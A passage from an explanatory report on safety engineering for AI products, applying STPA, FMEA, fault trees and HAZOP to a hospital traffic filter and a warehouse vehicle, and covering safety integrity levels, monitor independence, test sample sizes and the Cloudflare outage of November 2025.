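Next, the analyst draws a diagram with each controller above the things it controls, so that commands run down the page and feedback runs up. At the top of the filter's diagram, the provider's release team approves models, feature lists and default thresholds. An update service delivers them to every customer. In the hospital, a network administrator sets the threshold, the monitor switch and an exemption list of connections that the filter may never block. At the bottom, the filter blocks or passes traffic. The feedback consists of delivery reports, counts of blocked connections, the monitor's alarms, and phone calls from clinicians who can't log in.

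The diagram has to cover more than the machine in the hospital's server room. Bloomfield and Rushby say complex systems can fail because the system boundary was drawn too narrowly, around only the equipment or the algorithm, and they want it to include the distribution of updates. A provider who leaves out the update service will miss the error that reaches every customer at once.

Every controller acts on an internal model of whatever it controls, which Leveson and Thomas call a process model. The filter's model of a connection is a score, while the administrator's model might include the belief that the monitor is on. When the model is wrong, a controller can give a harmful command while following its rules exactly.

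Drawing the diagram can itself expose gaps. In the filter's case, the update service receives confirmation that a file has arrived, but no signal showing whether the wards can still reach the laboratory. Engineers at Google have found that feedback paths are a common weak point. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, describe an automatic tool that reduced the computing quota of any internal service that used less than its share. In 2021, the tool calculated correctly, but from wrong usage data, and scheduled a deep cut for a critical service. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could object, but the system never notified anyone of the pending cut, and an outage followed.

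### Four questions for each control action

For every command in the diagram, the analyst asks whether a hazard could arise in any of four ways:

- The controller does not give the command.
- The controller gives it wrongly, either in a situation where it does harm or with too much, too little or the wrong direction.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.

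Leveson and Thomas say these four categories are provably complete. The last applies only to commands that have a duration, and a block has one, so all four apply to the filter. It can fail to block an intruder, block a laboratory result, block an intruder too late to stop them copying the records, or keep a ward machine cut off for hours after a false alarm.

An entry must state the context that makes the command harmful. For example, "The filter blocks a connection that carries a bedside alarm" describes an unsafe control action, while "The filter blocks a connection" describes only what the hospital bought the product to do. The context must be the real situation, not the controller's assessment of it. If the model misclassified the alarm as an attack, that error is a cause, which the analyst looks for in the next step.

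The same questions apply to people. An administrator can forget to turn the monitor back on, and a release team can withdraw a faulty model too late.

Leveson and Thomas argue that an outcome should stay on the list even if a safeguard already covers it, because in the worst case the safeguard fails too or does not suit the situation. For example, a silent central alarm still belongs on the list even though nurses can walk to the bedside. Nobody would deliberately design a filter to block alarms because nurses can check on patients in person.

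### The causal path

The analyst then works backwards from each unsafe control action to its possible causes. A controller may give a harmful command because it has broken down, because its decision rule is flawed or out of date, because another controller gave it a harmful instruction, or because its internal model of the situation is wrong. A correct command can also fail, for example when the filter orders a block but the network switch does not carry it out.

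Leveson and Thomas list incorrect configuration among the causes of problems in sensors and in the devices that carry out commands. In an AI product, configuration is worth checking separately. The analyst checks whether a wrong value for any item, from the model version to the monitor switch, could start a path to a hazard. To cover attacks, Leveson and Thomas also ask in their handbook whether an adversary could falsify, block or intercept the signal at each link. The same wrong threshold can then appear in the analysis twice, once as a typing mistake and once as sabotage.

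A path that ends in missing information is unfinished, because the provider wouldn't know what to fix. For example, "The administrator did not know that the monitor was off" needs a reason, such as a status light that shows whether the monitor is installed but not whether it is running.

### The worst cases for the traffic filter

The worst credible outcome is the most severe result for which somebody can describe a causal path. Applied to the filter, the five steps might produce this table:

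| Case | Unsafe control action | Causal path | Worst credible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted threshold | Block given wrongly | In the new model a high score means "harmless", and the filter still blocks everything above 0.8 | Bedside alarms stop while attacks pass, and a patient dies before anyone notices |
| Stale model | Block not given | An expired certificate stops the updates, the filter keeps its last model, and a new kind of attack scores low | Ransomware disables ward machines, and the hospital turns patients away |
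| Wrong feature list | Block given wrongly | Two columns change places, and the steady small messages from bedside monitors now look like an attack | A ward loses its central alarms, and a patient deteriorates unseen |
| Disabled monitor | Alarm not given | A technician turns the monitor off for a test and leaves it off; weeks later the model begins to score everything as harmless | Intruders copy patient records for months |
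| Clinicians locked out | Block kept too long | Hundreds of log-ins at a shift change resemble password guessing, and the setting for the length of a block is 24 hours | Emergency staff cannot see a patient's allergies and give a fatal drug |
| Intrusion let through | Block given too late | A time limit passes any connection that the model has not scored yet, and an attacker floods the filter to slow it down | An intruder changes drug doses in the records |
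| Administrator locked out | Block kept too long | The exemption list lacks the administrator's own console, and a false block cuts it off | A harmful block lasts until somebody reaches the server room, and treatment comes too late |
| All customers hit at once | Release given wrongly | The provider sends one faulty feature list to every filter within minutes | Hospitals across a region lose treatment traffic together, and patients die because ambulances have nowhere to divert |

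Five of the eight paths need no attacker: the inverted threshold, the wrong feature list, the two lock-outs and the faulty release. A security company could easily miss all five, because it usually relies on threat modelling, which looks for ways an adversary could harm the system. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) describes threat modelling as ill-suited to finding the harm a system may do to its surroundings.

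A failure that affects all customers at once does more harm than the same failures would do separately. When one hospital's network fails, the neighbouring hospital is the backup. If both hospitals bought the same filter, a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several copies of a product, removes that backup. An analysis of a single installation would not reveal this.

### What the older methods find and miss

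Engineers had other ways of finding hazards long before STPA, and many providers already use one of them.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. The analyst lists every part of a system, or every step of a process, and asks how each could fail and what would follow. Each failure mode then gets three scores, often from 1 to 10, for severity (S), likelihood of occurrence (O) and difficulty of detection (D). Their product is the risk priority number:

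RPN = S × O × D

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) applies FMEA to a clinical process that includes an AI system. It defines the scores by frequency. The worst score for occurrence means failure in more than 5 percent of cases, and the worst score for detection means a failure has a more than 20 percent chance of going unnoticed. A full analysis of a complex workflow can take a long time.

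FMEA suits configuration well because the analyst must consider every item, but its ranking can mislead in a search for worst cases. Suppose the faulty release to all customers scores 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 3 for detection, which multiply to 30. A filter that blocks visitors' web pages might score 3, 8 and 2, which multiply to 48, so this nuisance would rank above a regional disaster. A provider who uses FMEA to find the worst outcomes should sort by severity first.

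Fault tree analysis runs from the top down. Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts from one unwanted event and asks repeatedly what could cause it, joining the causes with AND and OR. Take the event T, "a bedside alarm does not reach the nurses". It happens if the filter wrongly blocks the alarm (B) and the exemption list lacks the bedside monitor (E), or if the network cable fails (N):

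T = (B AND E) OR N

The minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of causes that suffice for the event, here {B, E} and {N}. The filter has some protection because B and E must occur together, but a single faulty update file (U) can cause both if it contains the model's feature list and the exemption list. {U} is then a cut set on its own. A fault tree shows this weakness clearly if the analyst knows about the shared file, but it can't identify a top event that nobody thought of.

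A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) examines deviations from the design. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the work of five or six people from different disciplines under a leader. The team applies guidewords such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "late" and "other than" to each element of the design. Applying "reverse" to the threshold gives the inverted filter, "late" to updates the stale model, and "other than" to the feature list the swapped columns. The method's weakness is that it takes the design as the standard. If the specification calls for a 24-hour block after a suspicious log-in, the clinicians are locked out without any deviation from the design.

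| Method | Starting point | Best at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Each part or step | Wrong values in individual configuration items | Combinations of causes; harm from parts that work as designed |
| Fault tree | One unwanted event | Combinations, and single causes that defeat several safeguards | Events that nobody has named |
| HAZOP | Each element of the design, with guidewords | Reversed, late, missing or excessive values | Harm from a design that everyone follows correctly |
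| STPA | Losses and the control diagram | Missing feedback, and conflicts between people and software | Purely physical effects, such as the spread of a fire |

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison they know of, STPA found all the scenarios that the traditional methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Two independent studies support only part of this claim.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA. Twenty-one students, randomly divided into three groups, applied the methods to the control software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. STPA yielded a larger number of distinct software safety requirements than the other methods, but it took these novices longer. They found it neither easier nor harder to use.

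Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on one collision avoidance system for cars. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, but only 13 appeared on both lists. Each method missed several hazards that the other found, which contradicts the handbook's claim. This is a single case, and the exact counts depend on how one matches the hazards, because some from STPA were more abstract than their FMEA counterparts. Still, a provider using either method alone would have missed more than a quarter of the 30 hazards that the two found together.

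### Do hardware methods suit AI?

Khlaaf, writing for the security firm Trail of Bits, objects to using FMEA and fault trees on AI. Both methods, Khlaaf argues, were developed for hardware parts that fail at random, such as relays, whose rate of wearing out engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause in the design and only a change to the design removes them. For example, a filter with an inverted threshold fails on every connection, rather than once in ten thousand hours, until somebody corrects the setting.

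Khlaaf adds that FMEA focuses on defects in components and so misses failures that arise when components interact. The problem is worse for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf recommends methods that start from the whole system, including STPA and the US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E.

Those who adapt FMEA respond by changing what counts as a failure. Sulaman and colleagues explain that in software FMEA, a component can "fail" by behaving incorrectly without breaking down. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) goes further with a version called AI-FMEA, in which failure modes can originate in data, models, tools, human and organisational processes, attacks or governance. For each failure mode, the analyst records typical causes, observable signals and controls. The resulting table can include changed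 data formats, poorly calibrated scores and unclear escalation paths.

This answers half of the objection, since an adapted FMEA can include failures that aren't random, such as a wrong feature list. The occurrence score is still a problem because no one has failure statistics for a new model on a new hospital's traffic. The score will often be a guess, and multiplying it by two other scores makes it look more exact than it is. Khlaaf also accepts FMEA for component defects as part of a wider analysis. Both sides could therefore accept using STPA to search for hazards and FMEA as a second pass over the individual parts and settings, without relying on its risk numbers.

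### Trials on AI products

Published trials on AI are still few and small. The most detailed counts come from a text-to-image product. For *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed 8 people who developed, evaluated or managed such systems. They then applied unmodified FMEA and STPA to three stages of the product's life, spending 10 to 12 hours on each analysis.

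| Stage | Failure modes found by FMEA | Unsafe control actions found by STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the image model with filters for prompts and pictures | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |

FMEA and STPA each produced 47 findings, but the findings differed. FMEA traced both too little and too much filtering of sensitive data to wrong filter thresholds. STPA also found such errors, as well as several organisational ones. For example, the team responsible for the filtering rules might deliver them too late for the product team to build them in. The product team also received no feedback from the filter that checked the finished pictures. The provider of the traffic filter could lack similar feedback if its release team never sees what the filter blocks in hospitals.

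The study shows that the methods produce plausible entries without detailed knowledge of the model, but it can't show how many real failures the methods would have prevented. Rismani and colleagues call their analyses illustrative and point out that predictions of failures that have not happened are hard to validate. Their team also had no safety engineer with ten years' experience.

More recent work adapts STPA to particular kinds of AI. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets STPA's steps for control policies learned by trial and error, because these policies have no engineered parts for the analyst to examine separately. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) discusses STPA in the design of a system that helps operators judge where leaking hydrogen will spread. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies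 STPA to the risk of people losing control of highly capable AI.

### Credible, imaginable and within the design basis

A worst-case outcome is credible if every link in the causal path to it could occur in the system as built. Without this limit, the list would never end. For example, someone might imagine the traffic filter killing patients by switching off their ventilators. The filter can only block or pass connections, so if the ventilators run without the network, it has no way to stop them and the outcome doesn't belong on the list. If the provider later replaces the filter with an AI agent that is allowed to send commands to other devices, a path exists and the outcome should be listed. Credibility therefore depends more on permissions and connections, which the provider can check, than on how far-fetched an outcome sounds.

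A path can be credible even if it is unlikely or requires more than one fault. A monitor can stay disabled for months, and a second fault at any time in those months could complete the path. Analysts sometimes overlook this and rule out a path because two things would have to go wrong on the same day.

Nuclear engineers also define a "design basis", which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as the worst-case challenges from the environment that a system has to handle. Banks and other financial firms use a similar idea for threats, and a provider can adapt it to configuration errors. The filter's design basis might include any single wrong configuration item, any single faulty release that reaches all customers, and either of these while the monitor is off. The filter must handle all of these without a loss. A fire in the server room during a regional power cut might be outside the design basis,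 and the hospital would then have to rely on its emergency plans.

Choosing which worst-case outcomes to plan for determines who bears which risk, so the provider should record the choice, give reasons and tell the hospital. The choice can also be wrong, as it was at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where engineers had prepared for a tsunami of about 6 metres and one of roughly 14 metres struck in March 2011.

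### When to stop

No analyst can prove that a list of hazards is complete. A provider can still set conditions for stopping:

- Every loss has at least one hazard, and every unsafe control action leads to a hazard on the list. If one doesn't, a hazard is missing.
- Every control action has an answer to all four questions, or a written reason why a question does not apply.
- Every configuration item appears in at least one causal path, or has a written reason why no value of it could do harm.
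- The analyst has considered each of the operating limits, the conditions for which the AI component was designed and tested, and what happens outside them.
- A second team, working with another method and without sight of the first list, finds only variants of known hazards.

The comparison by Sulaman and colleagues suggests how far a single pair of analyses may fall short of the last condition. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting how many animals appear in both. Applied to hazards, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap:

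21 × 22 / 13 ≈ 36

The two methods together found 30 hazards, so about six more may have escaped both. The formula assumes that the two methods find hazards independently. In practice, obvious hazards probably turn up on both lists and obscure ones on neither, so the number missed is likely to be higher. A provider can make the same calculation with its own two lists, and a small overlap between them is a reason to keep looking for hazards.

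Developers must also review the list of worst-case outcomes whenever the product changes, including when they add a safeguard. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay brings new hazards if it fails. The filter's exemption list also creates a hazard, because it keeps bedside alarms flowing but gives an intruder a reason to pose as a bedside monitor.

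### The dispute over worst-case thinking

STPA excludes probability by design. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method and see no point at this stage in arguing over whether the best or the worst case is more likely. The dispute over whether people should reason this way is older than STPA.

The sociologist Lee Clarke defends worst-case thinking in *Worst Cases* (2006). Clarke argues that organisations that ask only how probable a disaster is tend to dismiss rare disasters and are unprepared when they happen. Clarke wants them also to ask what is possible and how bad it would be. This matters most for events so rare that nobody has good data on them, because a very low probability estimate may then reflect ignorance more than safety. Clarke intends this "possibilistic" thinking to complement the use of probabilities.

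The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more wary. *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) describes "probability neglect", in which people who vividly picture a dreadful outcome pay little attention to how unlikely it is. They then support precautions that cost more than they save or create new dangers. Sunstein still accepts special precautions against catastrophic and irreversible harm. When nobody can assign probabilities, it can even be reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, if it does not cost too much.

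Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, argued in a 2010 essay that worst-case thinking considers the harm an action might do but ignores the benefits, and that it can justify almost any policy as well as its opposite. But he does not dismiss extreme outcomes. In *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018), he warns that insecure connected devices can now cause physical catastrophes, and he calls for government regulation.

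The traffic filter supports Schneier's point about opposite policies. A provider who considers only intrusions will block every doubtful connection, making it more likely that a bedside alarm will fail to sound. One who considers only the alarm will allow them all, increasing the risk of an intrusion. Listing both outcomes shows the conflict, but choosing between the policies requires some estimate of how often each outcome would happen and the downsides of each precaution.

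Clarke and Sunstein come closest to agreeing about a faulty release that reaches all customers at once. A new provider has no record from which to estimate how likely this is, and many people could die. Sending each update to a few hospitals first would limit the damage. The other hospitals would wait somewhat longer for protection against new attacks, but even a critic of worst-case thinking could accept a short wait.

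## Setting how reliable and how fast each safeguard must be

Besides an entry such as "the vehicle hits a crouching worker", an engineer needs to know how often the safeguard may fail, how quickly it must act, and what the product should do afterwards. The assessment catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues contains a scheme for deriving such requirements from the entry.

### From a worst case to a requirement

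The provider first decides how much risk is acceptable. Under the catalogue, the provider should set targets for the probability of damage and for the damage itself, including the severity of injuries and the number of people affected. The provider should also argue that the risk is acceptable if the product meets these targets.

Next, the provider lists the error areas, meaning the kinds of harmful input or output that the safeguards must intercept. A dirty lens is one example. Each area needs a detection method and at least one fallback. A fallback may cover only part of an area, as long as another covers the rest.

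Every detection method needs a reliability target and a maximum response time. It also needs a trigger threshold if the model's performance can decline gradually, for example when grease builds up on the lens. If the provider can't measure how well the test data cover an area, it must discuss how far the results apply to untested cases. A fallback that leads to a safe state needs its own trigger, response time and, where applicable, reliability target. It also needs a description of the safe state and a limit on the damage that can be tolerated before the system reaches it.

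For the warehouse vehicle, suppose the maker adds a separate distance sensor and a monitor that compares its readings with the camera model's detections. One row of the maker's table might contain these entries, shown here from top to bottom:

| Requirement | Entry for the warehouse vehicle |
|---|---|
| Worst credible outcome | The vehicle hits a crouching worker at full speed |
| Error area | The camera model reports no person while one is in the path |
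| Detection method | A monitor compares the model's detections with the distance sensor |
| Trigger threshold | In five checks in a row, the sensor reports an unmapped object within 2 m and no "person" score reaches 0.5 |
| Reliability of detection | The monitor misses at most 1 in 100 of the people the model misses |
| False alarms | At most one needless stop per shift |
| Fallback | Brake to a standstill and wait until somebody clears the alarm |
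| Response time | 0.83 seconds in total: 0.5 for the monitor and 0.33 for the controller and brakes |
| Reliability of the fallback | The vehicle fails to stop at most once in 100,000 activations |
| Maximum damage during the transition | Damage to the load, but no contact with a person |

The catalogue's minimum points don't include a limit on false alarms, but the vehicle needs one. A monitor that runs 10 checks a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. If 1 check in 10,000 gave a false alarm and a single alarm were enough to stop the vehicle, the vehicle would stop needlessly about 29 times per shift, and somebody would soon switch the monitor off. Requiring five alarms in a row prevents many of these stops, but it also makes the vehicle slower to stop when it needs to.

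The requirements change if the product keeps working after an error, as the hospital's filter would by using its short list of fixed rules. The provider then has to specify which functions continue, how reliably and for how long, and when the product must switch to a safe state. Under the catalogue, no single error in this mode may lead to a loss of safety, and the product should report each error to the user where that is proportionate.

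The same error can call for different fallbacks in different situations. In an example from Poretschkin and colleagues, a self-driving car detects an object but its position is too uncertain. If the last known safe distance to the object was large for the car's speed, the car can briefly ignore the detection. Otherwise it should brake at once.

### How much time a safeguard has

The response deadline is the time between an error and the harm it would cause. Detection and fallback must both finish within it. For a vehicle that approaches a stationary person at speed v, brakes at rate a and has a free distance d when the error begins, the time left before the brakes must take hold is:

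T = (d − v²/2a) / v

The warehouse vehicle travels at 1.5 m/s and brakes at 1.5 m/s², so it needs 0.75 m to stop. With 2 m free, it can travel for another 1.25 m, or 0.83 seconds, before it must brake.

Suppose the monitor examines every other picture from a camera that takes 20 per second, so it makes 10 checks per second. Five checks take 0.5 seconds and leave 0.33 seconds for the controller and brakes. Ten checks take 1 second, which is too long. Even if the brakes then engaged instantly, the vehicle would be moving at almost 0.9 m/s when it reached the worker.

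The deadline depends heavily on the conditions:

| Situation, with 2 m free | Time left | Five checks (0.5 s) | Ten checks (1 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker crouches in place, dry floor | 0.83 s | In time | Too late |
| The same, but the vehicle travels at 1 m/s | 1.67 s | In time | In time |
| A wet floor halves the braking rate | 0.33 s | Too late | Too late |
| Worker walks towards the vehicle at 1 m/s | 0.10 s | Too late | Too late |

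The maker must therefore calculate the deadline for the worst conditions within the vehicle's operating limits. To protect the approaching worker with the same monitor, the maker would have to raise the trigger distance from 2 m to about 3.8 m or reduce the vehicle's speed.

For the hospital's filter, the deadline can rule out a type of safeguard. If nurses must receive a bedside alarm within 10 seconds, a monitor that checks for a jump in blocked connections over a minute is too slow to protect that alarm, however reliable it is. The provider has to prevent the block, for example with the exemption list. The monitor can still help against slower harm, such as a ward losing access to laboratory results for hours.

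### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. For a function that must act no more than once a year, the standard limits the probability that it fails when needed. For a function that acts more often or continuously, it limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

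| Level | Probability of failure when needed (rare use) | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

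People step into the vehicle's path far more than once a year, so the right-hand column applies. Suppose the risk assessment calls for SIL 2, and that about once an hour only the brakes can prevent a collision. The safety function must fail in fewer than one in a million of these encounters. A camera model and monitor that together miss 1 person in 10,000 fail at least 100 times too often. In a fleet of 50 vehicles that each run 2,000 hours a year, they would miss about 10 people a year, whereas a function at the maximum failure rate for SIL 2 would miss about one person every ten years.

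The numbers in the table cover only random hardware failures. IEC 61508 deals with systematic failures by prescribing techniques for development and checking. A model that misses crouching people fails systematically, so the vehicle's electronics could meet the SIL 2 figure even if its model missed one person in a hundred. A provider who quotes a SIL for an AI product should therefore state whether it covers the model's mistakes.

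A planned international standard for AI safety in cars would limit autonomous driving to one incident per 10,000 operating hours, according to the researcher Li Bo in a Chinese state media report, *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (2026). The standard is supposed to divide this allowance among AI subsystems and driving situations. The overall limit is ten times the maximum failure rate for SIL 1, although Li doesn't specify whether every incident counted would be dangerous.

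### AI inside a safety function or beside it

ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, addressed these problems in a technical report, TR 5469, which India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report gives non-binding guidance. It notes that established functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it.

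TR 5469 proposes sorting AI by its role in the product. Applied to the warehouse vehicle, the levels look like this:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-relevant system, and can make decisions automatically | The camera model triggers the brakes |
| A2 | Part of that system, but makes no such decisions | A learned novelty detector only reports unusual pictures |
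| B1, B2 | Used only during development, with or without automated decisions in the resulting function | An AI tool helps write the braking software |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The camera slows the vehicle early, and a conventional scanner makes the emergency stop |
| D | Outside the safety function and reliably separated from it | A route planner that cannot influence the brakes |

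A second scale covers how well engineers can verify the technology. They can develop and check Class I technology under existing standards. Class II needs additional methods, and according to the report, no adequate methods are known for Class III. One product can contain components from several classes. The software libraries beneath a neural network may belong to Class I, while the trained network is more likely to belong to Class II or III. At every level from A1 to C, the scheme allows only models that stop learning once development ends, so a camera model that kept learning in the warehouse could not be part of the safety function.

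At A1, the vehicle's maker has to show that the camera model is reliable enough to protect people. At C, a conventional safety function already reduces the risk to an acceptable level, and the camera adds protection that the safety case does not depend on.

In *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, Beckers (2025) recommends the second arrangement under current conditions. Beckers argues that classical methods cannot rigorously prove that AI is safe, because tiny changes in conditions can alter a model's decision and nobody can test every situation. German testing bodies have drawn up a test principle for "assistance systems". These systems do not formally count toward the required risk reduction and may only supplement existing safety functions. They must still be reliable, make their limits clear to the operator and create no new hazards.

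Under this arrangement, the conventional scanner has to stop the vehicle in every situation that the safety case covers, so the maker can't use the camera as a reason to drive faster or leave out the scanner. If only the camera can detect some people, such as somebody leaning into the aisle above the scanner's beam, then the camera is performing a safety function, whatever the maker calls it.

ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, the TS 22440 series, but do not appear to have published it yet. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets out requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. DIN lists Part 2 as guidance, and the British standards body BSI describes Part 3 as examples. The latest step recorded for Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial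 intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, is that comments on a committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. A maker who needs an argument for its camera today therefore has to build one from TR 5469, the older standards and its own evidence.

### When detector and monitor miss the same person

Adding a monitor seems to make high reliability cheap. If the camera model misses 1 person in 100, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those, the two together miss 1 in 10,000:

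0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

This holds only if the monitor is as good at catching the model's misses as it is at catching anything else. Suppose that 10 percent of the model's misses have a cause that also blinds the monitor. The monitor then fails in all of those cases and in 1 in 100 of the others:

0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.00109

The pair now misses about 1.1 people in 1,000, almost 11 times as many. Improving the monitor hardly helps, because even one that never failed in the remaining 90 percent of cases would leave the pair missing 1 in 1,000. If the maker instead cuts the share of common causes from 10 percent to 1 percent, the rate falls to about 2 in 10,000. The maker therefore gains far more by working to separate the two parts than by tuning either one.

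In the vehicle, common causes could include a shared lens, a shared power supply, a configuration file that holds both thresholds, or training pictures with too few crouching people. The distance sensor avoids the shared lens. It also avoids the gap in the training pictures, provided that no part of the monitor was trained on the same pictures.

TR 5469 allows a monitor that uses AI, but the maker has to justify how independent the monitor is from the main model. The report suggests combining redundancy with diversity, for example different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. None of these guarantees independence. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 programmers separately wrote software to the same specification. Across a million test cases, several versions failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were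 independent.

Calculations based on failure rates are even less reliable for a security function, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. Once an attacker finds one connection that passes both the filter and its monitor, they can use it repeatedly, and a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 on ordinary attack traffic then gives little protection.

### How many tests a target requires

A maker who claims that the pair misses at most 1 person in 10,000 has to support that figure. The simplest evidence is a series of trials without a miss. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean series would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

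(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Supporting a claimed miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a miss. A single miss raises the upper bound on the miss rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so the maker then needs about 47,000 trials in total.

A product that only just meets its target, with a true miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, has only a 5 percent chance of passing this test, which requires 30,000 trials without a miss. At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 74 percent. The maker therefore has to build something considerably better than the figure it wants to claim, or plan a longer test that allows a few misses.

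The trials should be separate encounters, with different people, postures, lighting and positions. At 20 pictures a second, the camera takes 30,000 pictures in 25 minutes, but most are nearly identical to the one before, so each picture should not count as a separate trial.

Testing the parts separately takes less work, because about 300 trials without a miss are enough to support a miss rate of 1 in 100 for one part. But multiplying the results again assumes that the parts fail independently. To avoid that assumption, the maker has to test the monitor on people the model has missed. The test needs about 300 such people, and a model that misses 1 person in 100 takes about 30,000 encounters to produce that many. A collection of known misses shortens the work, but only for the kinds of miss that somebody has already found.

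The 3/n rule also assumes that every trial has the same chance of failure. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, consider this assumption rarely adequate for learned components, because a vision system, for example, is more likely to fail in heavy rain than in clear weather. Their method divides the operating conditions into situations, estimates the failure rate in each, and weights the estimates by how often the situations occur. When they applied it to a road-scene object detector, they found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single overall rate did not show.

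In the warehouse, suppose people crouch in 3 percent of encounters, and the model and monitor together miss 1 in 100 crouching people but only 1 in 10,000 of everyone else. A crouching worker then faces 100 times the target risk, even though the average miss rate, about 4 in 10,000, looks close to the target. Ordinary trials could easily leave this unnoticed. Among 30,000 encounters, only about 900 would involve crouching, and even 900 without a miss could not support a claim that the miss rate for that posture is lower than 1 in 300.

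TR 5469 recommends including rare but dangerous events in the data in proportion to their risk rather than their frequency. The maker would then stage many more encounters with crouching people and report those results separately. All such figures depend on the test data resembling actual use, so they may not apply to a warehouse with different lighting or work clothes.

### Rates that testing cannot show

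A target ten times stricter requires ten times as many hours without a dangerous failure. To support a rate below one dangerous failure in a million hours, the upper limit of SIL 2, the maker would need 3 million hours without one. A single vehicle running day and night would take 342 years to reach that total, and 1,000 vehicles would take about four months. For one failure in a billion hours, the strictest figure in the SIL table, the 1,000 vehicles would need 342 years. A new model version can bring new failures, so the maker can't simply add its hours to those of the old one.

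*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that statistical methods cannot establish the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical software. Combining several separately written versions does not solve the problem. The calculation of the combined failure rate assumes that the versions fail independently, and experiments can't confirm that assumption at such low rates because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

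Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, conclude that combining test results with other evidence, such as good engineering practice or the structure of the system, raises the level of reliability that people can justify, but not by enough to reach the most extreme targets. They also show that a clean record proves little by itself. An observer who knows only that a program has run for a certain time without failing should give it roughly even odds of surviving for as long again.

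Both papers concern conventional software. For a trained model, which has no written specification, the other evidence is weaker still. Testing can still support modest claims. About 3,000 trials without a miss can support a claim of at most 1 miss in 1,000 encounters, and a large but feasible programme can support 1 in 10,000. If the vehicle needs 1 in a million, most of that reliability has to come from a simple mechanism that engineers can analyse in full, such as a conventional scanner wired to the brakes.

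## Stopping a bad configuration before it spreads

A reliability figure holds only for the configuration the provider tested. A wrong feature list or threshold sent out later can change every copy of the product within seconds. Two security companies have published detailed accounts of how this happened to them.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Every web request that Cloudflare handles passes through a program called the core proxy. One of the proxy's modules, Bot Management, runs a machine learning model that scores whether a request comes from a person or a bot, and customers can write rules that block requests by score. The model reads its list of inputs, called features, from a file. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its entire network so the model could keep up with new bots.

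At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions in the database behind the file, as part of work to make its queries safer and more reliable. The database held two descriptions of the same table, one for general use and one for the underlying storage. The query that built the feature file requested the table's columns without specifying which description to use. It had access to only one until the new permissions gave it access to both, which added duplicate features to the file.

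The proxy reserved memory for at most 200 features. When a file contained more than that, the code that read it returned an error. The newer version of the proxy did not handle the error, so it crashed, and visitors to customers' websites saw an error page.

Cloudflare's published numbers are not quite consistent. The company was using about 60 features, and it says in one passage that the file doubled and in another that the rows were "more than doubling". Doubling 60 gives only 120, and the file would have had to more than triple to exceed 200. Cloudflare does not explain the difference.

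Some customers were still on an older version of the proxy, which did not crash. It gave every request a bot score of zero, the score of an obvious bot, so rules that blocked bots also blocked real people. Customers whose rules did not use the score noticed nothing. The older proxy's failure was less disruptive overall but harder to detect, because it kept answering requests and reported no error.

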